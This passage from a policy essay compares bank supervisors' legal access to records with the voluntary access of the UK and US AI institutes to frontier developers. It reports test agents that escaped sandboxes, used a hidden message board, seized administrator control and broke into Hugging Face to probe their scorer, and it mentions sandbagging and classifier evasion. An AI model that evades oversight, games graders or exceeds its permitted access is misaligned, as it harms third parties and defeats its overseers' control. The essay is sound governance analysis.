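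White House involvement may also make developers less willing to share information. An engineer who might mention a doubt about a safeguard to a government scientist has reason to keep quiet if the remark could reach an official with influence over the launch, and the company's lawyers would probably advise the same. CAISI depends heavily on developers' openness because the agreements don't oblige them to hand over anything in particular.

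The arrangement has two possible benefits, but a formal reporting line would offer both and let Congress see who was giving the instructions. CAISI cannot delay a release, and a warning from its staff is more likely to have an effect if it goes straight to people who can call Altman. Supporters also hope that the centre will get more money. Under an informal reporting line, NIST remains officially responsible for CAISI even if the White House is making the decisions.

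AISI is not independent of politics either. It belongs to a government department that has signed partnerships with the companies it tests, and it needed a minister's help to regain access. But it has continued to publish detailed results, including some that embarrassed the developers and some from its own July tests that embarrassed AISI.

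## What bank examiners can see, compared item by item

AISI regained access to unreleased American models after a British minister lobbied the White House. A bank examiner who was refused access would not need a minister's help, because British and American law both penalise refusal.

### The American examiner

Three federal agencies examine American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises banks with a national charter. The Federal Reserve supervises state-chartered banks that have joined it as members, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits, supervises the other state-chartered banks.

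The OCC's power to examine banks dates from the National Bank Act of 1864 and is now codified at 12 U.S.C. 481, *Appointment of examiners; examination of member banks, State banks, and trust companies*. An examiner may make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers and agents under oath. The phrase does not distinguish a bank's loan book from its board minutes or its risk team's emails. The Comptroller decides how often examiners come.

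Examiners can also look into a bank's affiliates (companies under common ownership with it) as far as needed to understand how those companies affect the bank. If an affiliate refuses, its bank faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million a year, which a large bank could treat as a cost of doing business. But the bank may also forfeit its "rights, privileges, and franchises", including its permission to operate as a bank.

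Another statute, 12 U.S.C. 1820, lets all three agencies take testimony under oath about the affairs or ownership of any bank with insured deposits. It also requires a full on-site examination at least every twelve months, or every eighteen for well-run banks with less than $3 billion in assets. State examiners may conduct the examination in alternate years. The examinations take place whether or not the bank is launching anything, whereas AISI and CAISI mostly examine a developer's work when it has a new model to release.

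The OCC has long stationed resident examiners at the largest banks year-round. Section 481 lets the Comptroller decide how often to examine a bank, which is enough to justify a permanent team, though it does not require one. Resident examiners can read committee papers as they appear and ask about a decision while the people who made it still remember why, whereas an examiner who visits once a year has to reconstruct the reasons from the files.

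Section 481 sets no penalty for a false answer, but other laws do. The general ban on false statements to the federal government, 18 U.S.C. 1001, covers lies to examiners, and 18 U.S.C. 1517 makes corruptly obstructing a bank examination punishable by up to five years in prison.

The agencies can also act on what they find. Under the federal enforcement statute, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, they can order a bank to sell a loan or other asset, cancel contracts or hire qualified officers, and they can limit its activities.

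Banks pay for these examinations through fees. Under section 481, the OCC's fee income does not count as government money and is exempt from apportionment, the process through which the White House budget office releases funds to agencies. An administration that disliked the OCC's findings would therefore find it harder to cut the OCC's funding than CAISI's, because CAISI depends on a small annual allocation.

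### Secrecy and legal privilege

According to the OCC's *Bank Supervision* (2026), current rules restrict disclosure of everything the agency creates or obtains in its work, including examination reports and letters. With some exceptions, even the supervised bank may not disclose this material without the OCC's prior approval. The OCC considers the protection "necessary for the candid information exchange" on which supervision depends.

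The Federal Reserve's definition of confidential supervisory information, also on CustomsMobile, includes anything derived from the protected material. The definition relies on an exemption for bank examinations in the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI has no exemption of its own, so it would have to rely on a general one, such as the exemption for trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, an examiner who reveals without permission the names of a bank's borrowers or the collateral for their loans commits an offence.

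Two agencies have proposed loosening the rules on how banks share confidential supervisory information. In June 2026, the FDIC's board approved a proposal that would replace most of the agency's current provisions, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026). In August, the OCC proposed six situations in which a bank could share this information without asking first. These include sharing with affiliates and with American service providers that have signed confidentiality agreements, according to Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026). Neither proposal would reduce what examiners can see.

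Banks also worry about leaks from their supervisors. The trade group ICBA (2026) lists plans for cyber defences, proposed mergers and chief executive succession among the things banks must share. A breach at the OCC exposed highly sensitive information, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information* (2026).

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC responded in July 2026 with their *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*. They promised to tell affected banks about a serious breach within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened and identifying those banks. Banks can now flag highly sensitive documents, such as network diagrams, detailed results of simulated attacks or the technical details of a weak control. Examiners may then read them at the bank or through its own systems, or accept a redacted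 version. If examiners need a copy for the record, they can still take one with their superiors' approval.

Security researchers propose a similar arrangement for AI models, in which outsiders examine sensitive material where it is already kept. This would also suit information about weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring that the company leaves out of its public risk reports. An official could read the unredacted pages in Anthropic's offices, leaving no copy in a government system for an intruder to steal.

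Legal privilege is a harder problem for developers. A company can normally keep its lawyers' advice secret from people who sue it, but it may lose that protection by showing the advice to an outsider. Congress made an exception for banks in 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), quoted in JD Supra's *What's Privilege Got to Do With It*. A bank that gives a document to a federal, state or foreign bank supervisor, or to the federal consumer finance bureau, as part of supervision does not waive privilege against anyone else.

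Companies outside that system risk losing privilege. The law firm K&L Gates cites a 2012 ruling in which a federal appeals court joined most others in holding that giving privileged material to the government waives privilege "as to the world at large". An older case is closer to a frontier developer's position. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology had given privileged material to Defense Department auditors and argued that its contracts left it no choice. As Mondaq's *Disclosure of Privileged Communications and Work Product to Regulators* recounts, the court replied that MIT had voluntarily become a defence contractor.

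A developer that shares documents with CAISI under a voluntary agreement would have an even weaker argument than MIT's. Its lawyers could reasonably advise it to withhold, for example, a memo on its liability if a model helped someone attack a hospital, even if its executives were willing to share it. A confidentiality clause might stop CAISI from passing the memo on, but it couldn't bind a court in a case brought by someone else.

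Lawyers disagree about whether examiners can insist on seeing privileged material. JD Supra's article says examiners can interview a bank's own lawyers in full and examine their records. NYU's *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* argues the opposite, and Mondaq's article notes that the OCC's rules for enforcement cases put privileged documents off limits. Section 1828(x) protects a bank that shares its lawyers' advice but does not require it to share. The examiners' authority over "all the affairs of the bank" may therefore have at least one exception.

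### The British regulators

In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how they treat customers and behave in markets. Both get their main powers to obtain information from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, in *Part XI Information Gathering and Investigations* (2022).

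Section 165 lets either regulator send a bank a written notice requiring particular documents or information by a reasonable deadline. An officer with written authorisation, who may be an employee or an agent according to the FCA's handbook, can demand them "without delay". The regulator can require the bank to verify what it provides. It can send the same demand to other companies in the bank's group and to whoever controls the bank. Unlike section 481, section 165 explicitly limits the regulator to material it reasonably needs for its own work.

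Under section 166, the regulator can get a report from a "skilled person", an outside expert it appoints or approves. The bank and any contractor who has worked on the matter must give all the help the expert reasonably requires. A court can enforce this duty, and the regulator can make the bank pay for the report. METR did similar work when it read Anthropic's unredacted risk reports and interviewed staff, but only because Anthropic had invited it.

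Under section 165A, the PRA can also demand information from a company that provides services to banks if it believes that the service, or a failure to provide it, would seriously threaten the stability of the British financial system. This could cover an AI developer whose model British banks depend on. Before demanding information, the PRA would normally have to give the developer written reasons and consider its response, and it could ask only about financial stability. For example, it could ask what would happen to payments if the model went down, but not whether the model could help someone make biological weapons.

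All these powers depend on the regulator knowing what to ask for, so British rules also require banks to volunteer information. Under the PRA's Fundamental Rule 7 and the FCA's Principle 11, a firm must cooperate with its regulators and tell them anything they would reasonably expect to be told. If a bank's risk team discovers that an important model is badly wrong, the bank may have to report it without being asked. The published AISI memoranda contain no such duty. Anthropic's promise to notify the US government of serious jailbreaks is the closest American equivalent, but it covers far less.

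Regulators also know which person to question. Since 2016, larger British banks have had to put a named senior manager in charge of risk, and regulators must approve the appointment. This chief risk officer has a personal duty to be open with regulators, who can fine or ban anyone who breaches it. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, but it created the post itself and needs nobody's approval to fill it.

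Under section 177 of the 2000 Act, a person who knowingly or recklessly gives a regulator materially false information in response to a formal demand can go to prison for up to two years. To make the system less burdensome, the Treasury and both regulators began consulting in July 2025 on a lighter senior managers regime, in which fewer appointments would need advance approval. The consultation did not cover the powers in sections 165 and 166.

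### The international standard

Banking supervisors from many countries set common standards through the Basel Committee. These aren't law, but the Committee's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) describes them as "de facto minimum standards", and the International Monetary Fund and World Bank use them to assess countries.

*The Core Principles and assessment criteria* (Basel Committee, 2024) calls for supervisors to have "full access" to a bank's board, management, staff and records. This includes records held by suppliers and the right to visit the bank in person. Supervisors should be able to get any relevant internal management or governance information, and should punish misreporting. They should regularly meet the heads of control functions such as risk and audit, and meet independent directors separately when necessary. Banks must tell supervisors in advance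 about substantive changes to their activities.

Under the standard, the supervisor's head should also have a minimum term and be removed early only for reasons set out in law, and the authorities must make those reasons public. Neither government nor industry should interfere with the supervisor's operations. CAISI would fall well short, since it has lost two directors in a few months and reportedly answers in part to the White House. AISI would too, since it sits in a department that signs partnerships with the companies AISI tests. Neither institute is breaking a rule, because neither is a supervisor, but bank-style access normally comes with protection for the people who use it.

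### How American supervision has changed

American examiners still have these powers, but in a memo released in November 2025 the Federal Reserve told its examiners not to become distracted by "processes, procedures, and documentation". Fortune (2025) reported that industry groups praised the new guidelines and the previous head of supervision criticised them. Simpson Thacher's *Fed Issues New Principles to Significantly Shift Bank Supervisory Priorities* (2025) links them to an October 2025 proposal by the OCC and FDIC to revise their own approach to enforcement.

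The Federal Reserve went further in April 2026. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026) sets out when an examiner may issue a formal criticism, known as a matter requiring attention, on grounds of a bank's safety and soundness. The bank must have a deficiency that has already significantly harmed its financial condition or, if not fixed in time, would create "a significant probability of significant harm". For lesser problems, examiners can offer a non-binding observation. They should also generally rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, unless the auditors are ineffective or haven't checked.

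Examiners can now compare several large banks at once, in what is called a horizontal review, only if a senior official decides that the benefits outweigh the costs. Guynn and Williams also encourage banks to report examiners who don't follow the new principles. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) contains a newer version dated 24 September, so some of the April wording may already be out of date.

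According to American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*, supervisors closed or downgraded "a number of" formal criticisms to fit the new principles. Separately, the agencies issued a final rule in April 2026 against basing supervision on reputation risk, the danger that bad publicity might harm a bank, and removed references to it from older documents (Mondo Visione, *US Federal Bank Agencies Remove Additional References to Reputation Risk*, 2026).

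The case for this is sensible, since an examiner who spends a month on badly filed minutes has less time for a bank that is running out of cash. But financial tests work best once a danger has become measurable. A supervisor who gives less attention to records gets less from the right to demand them, and those records may contain a risk team's unanswered warning long before they show any loss.

The new approach also affects how banks document their own models, which are mostly statistical tools, such as one that predicts which borrowers will default. In April 2026 the three agencies replaced 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC rescinded its earlier material at the same time in its *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text recommends that banks check a model before first using it and have independent experts challenge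 it, but supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the advice. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to an unsafe practice or breaks the law.

The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so a bank that used a frontier developer's model to answer customers would have to decide on suitable controls itself. Even a bank that bought an ordinary statistical model from a supplier might not get the underlying code or data, and the guidance suggests that it watch the results closely. The bank's limited access would be much like AISI's when it tests a model whose internals it can't inspect.

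### A request at a bank

Suppose a state-chartered bank that the Federal Reserve supervises uses a model to decide which small businesses to lend to. The bank has $10 billion of capital to absorb losses. An examiner wants to know whether the bank understood the model's weaknesses when it approved the model.

The examiner first asks for the validation report, in which people who did not build the model assess it. The report should cover the model's assumptions, compare its predictions with what happened, and include a monitoring plan. In this case, the model predicted that borrowers would default on 2% of the money lent each year. The validators thought a rate of 3% was more likely in a recession.

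The examiner then asks for the risk team's objections. The team wanted the bank to delay using the model until the developers had corrected the error. If the bank follows the guidance, the team has the expertise to criticise the model and enough standing to get it changed. If nobody wrote the objections down, the examiner can still ask the people involved what they said.

The next item, the approval record, shows that a committee overruled the risk team but limited lending under the model to $2 billion until someone fixed the model. It also lists the executives who agreed. If the committee had relied on advice from the bank's lawyers, the bank could share that advice with examiners without losing the right to withhold it from opponents in court.

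Finally, the examiner interviews the chief risk officer, under oath if necessary, and asks whether the bank has kept to the limit. The bank has lent $5 billion. The officer would have little reason to hide this, because he or she could be prosecuted for lying and the examiner could check the answer against the loan records.

The extra losses in a recession would be about 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million a year, which is 0.5% of the bank's capital. That probably isn't "significant harm" under the April 2026 principles, so the examiner might only be able to respond with a non-binding observation, even though they could prove that the bank had ignored its own limit. To issue a formal criticism, the examiner would have to show that the broken limit was a sign of a larger problem, such as a bank-wide habit of overruling the risk team.

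### The same request at a frontier developer

Suppose CAISI is testing a model that is good at hacking. The developer relies on a classifier to block dangerous requests, but its safety team has found that the classifier misses attacks that users spread over several conversations. An executive has approved the launch anyway, on condition that staff review every suspicious account within a day.

CAISI asks for the developer's report on the classifier, the equivalent of the validation report. CAISI has a good chance of getting it, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both shared details of their safeguards with government testers. But the developer could instead send a summary that leaves out the weakness, and nothing in the published material would entitle CAISI to the full report.

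There is no public case of either institute receiving a record of the safety team's objections or the executive's approval from any company. The developer might refuse to share these records, or its lawyers might advise against it because of the risk to privilege. CAISI might not know that the records exist, whereas an examiner at a bank that follows the guidance can start from the bank's inventory of models.

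An interview with the head of the safety team would need the company's consent. The company could offer an engineer instead, or insist that a manager attend. The head of safety would not be under oath. In the United States, lying to CAISI could still be a crime, since 18 U.S.C. 1001 covers false statements on matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, including voluntary statements. But the statute doesn't require a company to answer, and a vague reply would not violate it.

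If the developer refused everything, CAISI could complain to its parent, the Commerce Department, which showed in June 2026 that it can use export controls to get a product taken offline. That power gives the department influence over a developer, but it is a poor way to obtain a document. Officials would have to threaten a company's main business to find out who signed a form, and the developer could ignore the threat if it doubted they would carry it out. AISI's parent department has no comparable record of action against a developer.

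CAISI's one good option is to attack the classifier itself. If its staff think to spread a request over several conversations, they will find the weakness whatever the developer has told them. They still won't know that the launch depended on reviewing accounts within a day, or whether anyone is doing those reviews. A bank examiner could come back a month after the launch to check, but CAISI's testers would need the developer's agreement again.

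### The comparison

In the table, "documented" means that the official texts, an institute or a developer confirms the point, and "unknown" means that the public record doesn't settle it. No cell is marked "reported", the label for points that rest only on press accounts from unnamed sources, because journalists have covered disputes over access much more than what the agreements entitle the testers to.

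| Item | Bank examiners | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Statute in both countries | Documented: voluntary cooperation, with non-binding memoranda | Documented: voluntary agreements, text unpublished |
| Who sets the scope | The supervisor, within its legal remit | Unknown: the developer must agree, but the testing terms are unpublished | Unknown: the developer must agree, but the testing terms are unpublished |
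| Technical testing | Allowed, but examiners rely heavily on the bank's own validation | Documented: hands-on tests, including with safeguards off | Documented: hands-on tests, frequently with safeguards reduced or removed |
| Internal risk assessments | On demand | Unknown: Anthropic promised a capabilities report in 2025, with no public confirmation of delivery | Unknown: same promise, same lack of confirmation |
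| Governance records | On demand, with a dispute over legal advice | Unknown: no public example | Unknown: no public example |
| Risk staff | Supervisors can question them, in the US under oath | Unknown: only technical contact is on record | Unknown: only technical contact is on record |
| Continuity | Regular examinations, with resident teams at the largest US banks | Documented: mostly model by model, with one major model withheld before launch | Documented: mostly model by model, before and after release |
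| Confidentiality | Detailed rules, with legal privilege protected in the US | Unknown: the memoranda contain very little, and other terms are unpublished | Unknown: the terms are unpublished |
| Penalties for misleading answers | Fines or prison | Unknown: the memoranda contain none, and other terms are unpublished | Unknown under the agreements, though general US law punishes deliberate lies |
| Power to order changes | Yes, up to closing the bank | Documented: none | Documented: none, though its parent department controls exports |

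Publishing the agreements would probably fill the unknown cells on confidentiality terms. Those terms almost certainly exist, because no company would hand over an unreleased model without them. Publication might not fill the cells on governance records and risk staff, because an agreement could permit a developer to share such records even if the developer never has. An institute would need to disclose what it has actually received to fill those cells.

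### Where the institutes have more

AISI and CAISI do much more technical testing of their own than bank examiners do, which gives them evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's honesty. If a developer's report understated a model's hacking ability, the model's success on AISI's Zero Energy network would expose the error, unless the model was underperforming on purpose.

A bank examiner who reads a validation report is reviewing someone else's work. Under the Basel standard, supervisors should also check banks' figures independently, and they may run stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope in a crisis but rely mostly on data from the bank. The Federal Reserve's current principles discourage examiners from repeating checks that internal auditors have already made. By contrast, CAISI itself tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards before the company restored access to Fable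 5.

The institutes also tend to get involved earlier than bank examiners do. Examiners can ask about a model at any time, but a bank usually doesn't need their approval to start using one. Under the April guidance, a bank with an urgent business need may start using a model before its own validators have finished. A scheduled examination could then come months after the bank first used the model to make loans.

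Developers also give the institutes help that no examination statute requires, such as the special configurations OpenAI built for AISI's tests. A bank has to answer its examiners' questions, but it has less reason to suggest better ones. Developers offer some of this help because the agreements are voluntary, and if they faced penalties, they might route every conversation through their lawyers. That outcome is not inevitable, since the OCC also relies on candid exchanges with banks, but it gets them with the help of secrecy rules and a protection for privilege that CAISI cannot offer.

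AISI can also tell the public about a named product, which bank supervisors mostly cannot do. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Developments* states that banks' supervisory ratings are confidential. Under section 481, the OCC may publish a bank's examination report only if the bank has failed to act on the OCC's recommendations for 120 days, and it must give 90 days' notice. AISI published its results on GPT-6.2 Astra less than three weeks after the tests ended.

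## Whether government testers need a developer's internal records

AISI and CAISI already test models more directly than bank examiners do, so the case for also giving the institutes a developer's records depends on dangers that testing misses. Supporters of bank-style access argue that the danger from a developer depends on what its managers decide as well as on what its models can do. Internal records and risk staff can reveal those decisions, they argue, while testing a model before release doesn't. They conclude that a public body that knew about the decisions would act better than one that didn't, which is the hardest step of the argument to defend.

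### The argument

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an auditor can assess a model correctly but misjudge the company that built it. First, a developer has many models at once, including research versions and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so an auditor who sees only the best-behaved one may miss the most dangerous, a problem the paper calls "portfolio blindness". Staff may also change a filter or give the model a new tool after the audit. Parts that are safe on their own may be unsafe together. Finally, a company may protect its public product well but leave its weights exposed to thieves, who could then run the model without any safeguards.

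Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also focus on the company, arguing in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. But their argument concerns whom a law should apply to, and someone could accept it without wanting officials to read a developer's committee papers.

Testing can reveal some of a company's decisions. A tester who breaks a weak filter has found the result of a decision, though not the reason for it. But testing can't reveal decisions about models that the testers never receive, or how staff respond to an alarm at night. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessments in 2025 concentrated on models and paid little attention to how companies manage risk.

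One proposal is to let auditors read governance records and interview staff. An auditor who knows who wrote a document, and what pressure they were under, can better judge how far to trust it. Information from the company can also make test results more reliable. When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it gave OpenAI an "assurance checklist". METR's *Progress Report* (2025) records that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

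Records have limits too, because a company can falsify them. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit and acknowledge that the two feasible today are better at catching honest mistakes than deliberate deception.

The remaining claim is that a public body would act better if it had this information. Wills defends it in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* by proposing that officials have two powers that bank supervisors have: the power to obtain information from inside the company and discretion over how to respond. They might begin by passing on good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious danger, they could delay a launch or, in extreme cases, revoke a licence.

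AISI and CAISI have no such powers. If they received a worrying memo, they could warn ministers or officials and aim their next tests at the weakness it described. That would be useful, but much less so than what Wills proposes. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to do most of the auditing while governments set the standards and penalise negligent audits. So someone could believe that an outsider should read a company's records without believing that a government institute should do it.

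### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two developers, Northern AI and Southern AI, submit identical models and filters, and government testers get the same results for both. Both companies also use the model internally to write code, with a monitor that raises an alert if the model misbehaves. Northern AI's risk team approved the launch. Southern AI's risk team objected that nobody was on duty at night to answer the alerts, but an executive overruled the team.

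A tester would reach the same correct findings about both on how capable the model is and how hard its filters are to defeat. If stolen, Southern's model would be no more dangerous than Northern's.

An examiner would also learn that Southern had a gap in its night cover, who had accepted the risk and why.

Some invented numbers give an idea of how much this might matter. Suppose that in 10% of launches there is a serious flaw in how the company runs the model. Suppose also that risk teams object to 80% of the flawed launches and 20% of the sound ones. A tester who doesn't know about the objection would put the chance of a flaw at 10% for both companies. For Southern, the examiner's estimate would be:

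(0.10 × 0.80) ÷ (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) = about 31%

The same method gives just under 3% for Northern. Although the test results are identical, the examiner would have reason to consider Southern more than ten times as likely to have a serious flaw.

However, this depends on the risk teams being good at their job. If a team objected to sound launches as often as flawed ones, its objection would leave the estimate at 10%. Northern's clean file might only mean that its risk team was weak or afraid of the executives, so the examiner would need to interview people there as well. The objection also doesn't prove that Southern's executive was wrong. Any company with an independent risk team will sometimes overrule it, and a regulator that punished companies every time they did this would encourage them to appoint risk teams that never object.

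### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Unusually detailed accounts of the incident make it possible to check the argument against a real case.

OpenAI was measuring hacking ability with a benchmark called ExploitGym. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had solved, and some of those may be impossible. The agents worked in closed environments but could get software through an internal service called Artifactory. They found that they could also use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face.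 According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI's technical report also describes the warnings that came before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for one another in Artifactory |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees an agent using the message board, and instances of forbidden internet access |
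| 27 June | Responders to a security alert link it to an ExploitGym run and the message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking evaluations |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were involved |

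OpenAI says that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. Yet responders had identified the board more than a week earlier. Testing the model could not have revealed that this information had not reached the leaders.

A test before release would probably have missed the main model as well. METR found that about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI says it never intended to release. None of the published agreements would have required OpenAI to give that model to AISI or CAISI. This is a clear example of the portfolio blindness that Brundage and colleagues described six months earlier.

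The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, whose abilities US officials had previewed before its launch. Testers could have found signs of trouble in that model, and AISI did find it taking unsanctioned action on the internet in late July. But in an evaluation that OpenAI built afterwards, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it had the instructions and tools of the public version of ChatGPT, so a tester using that version might have seen almost no sign of trouble.

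Access to records would have helped only if officials had been reading them at the time. An examiner who visited once a year, or who had to request specific records, would probably have learned about the June alert after the attack. A resident examiner who read the incident log every day would have had two weeks to raise the alert before the break-in. Even then, the examiner might have agreed with the on-call staff, who knew more about the technology and still thought the run could continue.

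OpenAI's remedy is different. It now monitors agents' reasoning much more widely, and says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That would be a major improvement, but an alert had already reached the staff on 27 June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an experiment if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outsider would need the log of alerts and staff responses to check whether responders follow this rule.

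### What the investigators could see

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read the message board, analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine researchers.

OpenAI describes the agents as trying to steal the answers to their tasks, but METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers themselves. According to METR, they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had got those answers. If METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the agents' main motive for the break-in.

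The outside investigators also got better evidence by asking for it. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this sample, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much fuller set.

But OpenAI had agreed to only seven questions, nearly all about what the agents did and why. The investigation did not cover the earlier message boards, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the company's response. METR could therefore examine the agents' decisions in great detail, but not the managers' decisions. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work, although METR says the report discloses any redaction that was important to its conclusions.

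The case is therefore good evidence that outsiders learn more about a model's behaviour from internal records. There is less evidence about governance records, because the only account of the warnings and the company's response comes from OpenAI. That account does not name the people who advised against stopping the June run or explain their reasons. It is also unknown whether anyone objected when the evaluations resumed on 7 July, or whether AISI or CAISI heard about the problem before the public did. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. When it published the report, OpenAI was still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

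### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which had once held more than $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023 even though its supervisors had the kind of access that AISI and CAISI lack. The Federal Reserve's inspector general, quoted by the legal research site beSpacific, estimated that the failure cost the federal deposit insurance fund $16.1 billion.

The Federal Reserve (2023) reviewed its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank and found that the bank had 31 unaddressed warnings from supervisors when it collapsed, three times the average for similar banks. The supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. When they did find weaknesses, they did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Michael Barr, the vice chair who led the review, said that they had "failed to take forceful enough action" (Zahn, 2023, *Federal Reserve says it 'failed'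 in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*).

The review also blamed a shift in policy towards less assertive supervision. The Federal Reserve's April 2026 principles also move in that direction by making it harder for examiners to issue formal criticisms.

Regulators also closed Signature Bank and First Republic that spring. Tarullo's *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* (2026) ranks all three failures among the four largest in American history by assets, unadjusted for inflation. Three such failures in a few months are hard to blame on one careless team of examiners.

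These failures are strong evidence that access to records does not necessarily make a public body act better. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors let problems continue even though they could order changes, which AISI could not do. If AISI had received OpenAI's June incident report, it could have telephoned the company and warned a minister, but OpenAI could have carried on.

The failures do not prove that access is useless, because supervisors' successes are mostly invisible. A bank that fixes a problem in time doesn't collapse, and the warnings usually stay secret, so failed banks alone are a poor measure of supervision. Wills's longer paper, *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, argues that supervisors often use their powers effectively, even though they sometimes face little oversight themselves.

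Access also let reviewers find out what had gone wrong. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) to the review says that staff who had not supervised the bank could read the whole supervisory record and interview their colleagues. The Federal Reserve then published material it normally keeps confidential. The reviewers had only about six weeks and the benefit of hindsight, but they could establish what officials had known. If a model AISI had tested later caused a disaster, a similar review could examine AISI's test results, but it would depend on the developer or a court for information from inside the company.

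### Candour and leaks

An employee who suspects that a filter is failing should tell colleagues bluntly, before the evidence is complete. If officials could read the message, the employee might soften it or raise the concern by phone instead, and the company's lawyers would probably encourage this. Officials would then learn little from the records, and the company would lose a warning it needed. Companies with the most open internal debate would have the most to lose. If this happened often enough, giving officials access to records could make developers more dangerous.

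But employees of AI companies already have reason to worry about who will read their messages. In August 2026, the Iowa Attorney General and 14 other attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident and protect whistleblowers. Later that month, Alabama issued a subpoena, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). A lawyer might quote an employee's memo in open court, whereas bank examiners must normally keep such material secret.

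Supervision might therefore reduce developers' candour less than it first appears, if the law protected them as it protects banks. Neither institute can offer that protection today.

Records could also leak. Wills warns that a supervisor with access to company information may become a target for hackers. A body with records from five developers might hold a list of their unfixed weaknesses, including weaknesses in their monitoring that no outsider had found.

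METR's investigation shows that outsiders can feasibly read sensitive material on an AI developer's premises, as bank examiners can at banks. OpenAI limited METR's report to 30 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, although the team had read far more. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements, in which only some of an audit team see the most sensitive material, under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

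They also suggest using AI to summarise information that is too sensitive to share. METR's experience is a reason for caution. It used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts and found that the model often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents in them. In one case, the model failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive.

### Capture and cooperation

Officials who spend years with a company may come to see its problems as the company does. Wills thinks this risk is particularly serious when the company can pay much more than the government. An official who hopes to work at a developer has a reason not to embarrass it. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, a LessWrong post in favour of permanent supervision, also notes that this kind of regulation often suffers from capture. Resident examiners would be especially vulnerable to it.

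Testers who depend on invitations are under pressure too. METR accepted no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and that this awareness affected "judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. An examiner with a legal right of entry would not have to worry about losing access, but could still be tempted by a better-paid job.

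Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. These would reduce the temptation but make it harder to recruit people who know how frontier developers work.

An institute that became a supervisor might also lose the cooperation it now gets from developers. Their engineers, who now help with its tests, might do much less if a bad result could lead to a fine. AISI would then have a right to documents, but its testing, which is what it does best, would get worse.

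California's experience supports this concern. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the company had acknowledged losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but would not provide details of all the incidents. The state says its subpoenas produced little more than public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the state and points to its published reports. If California's account is accurate, the state obtained much less through its subpoenas than METR did by invitation.

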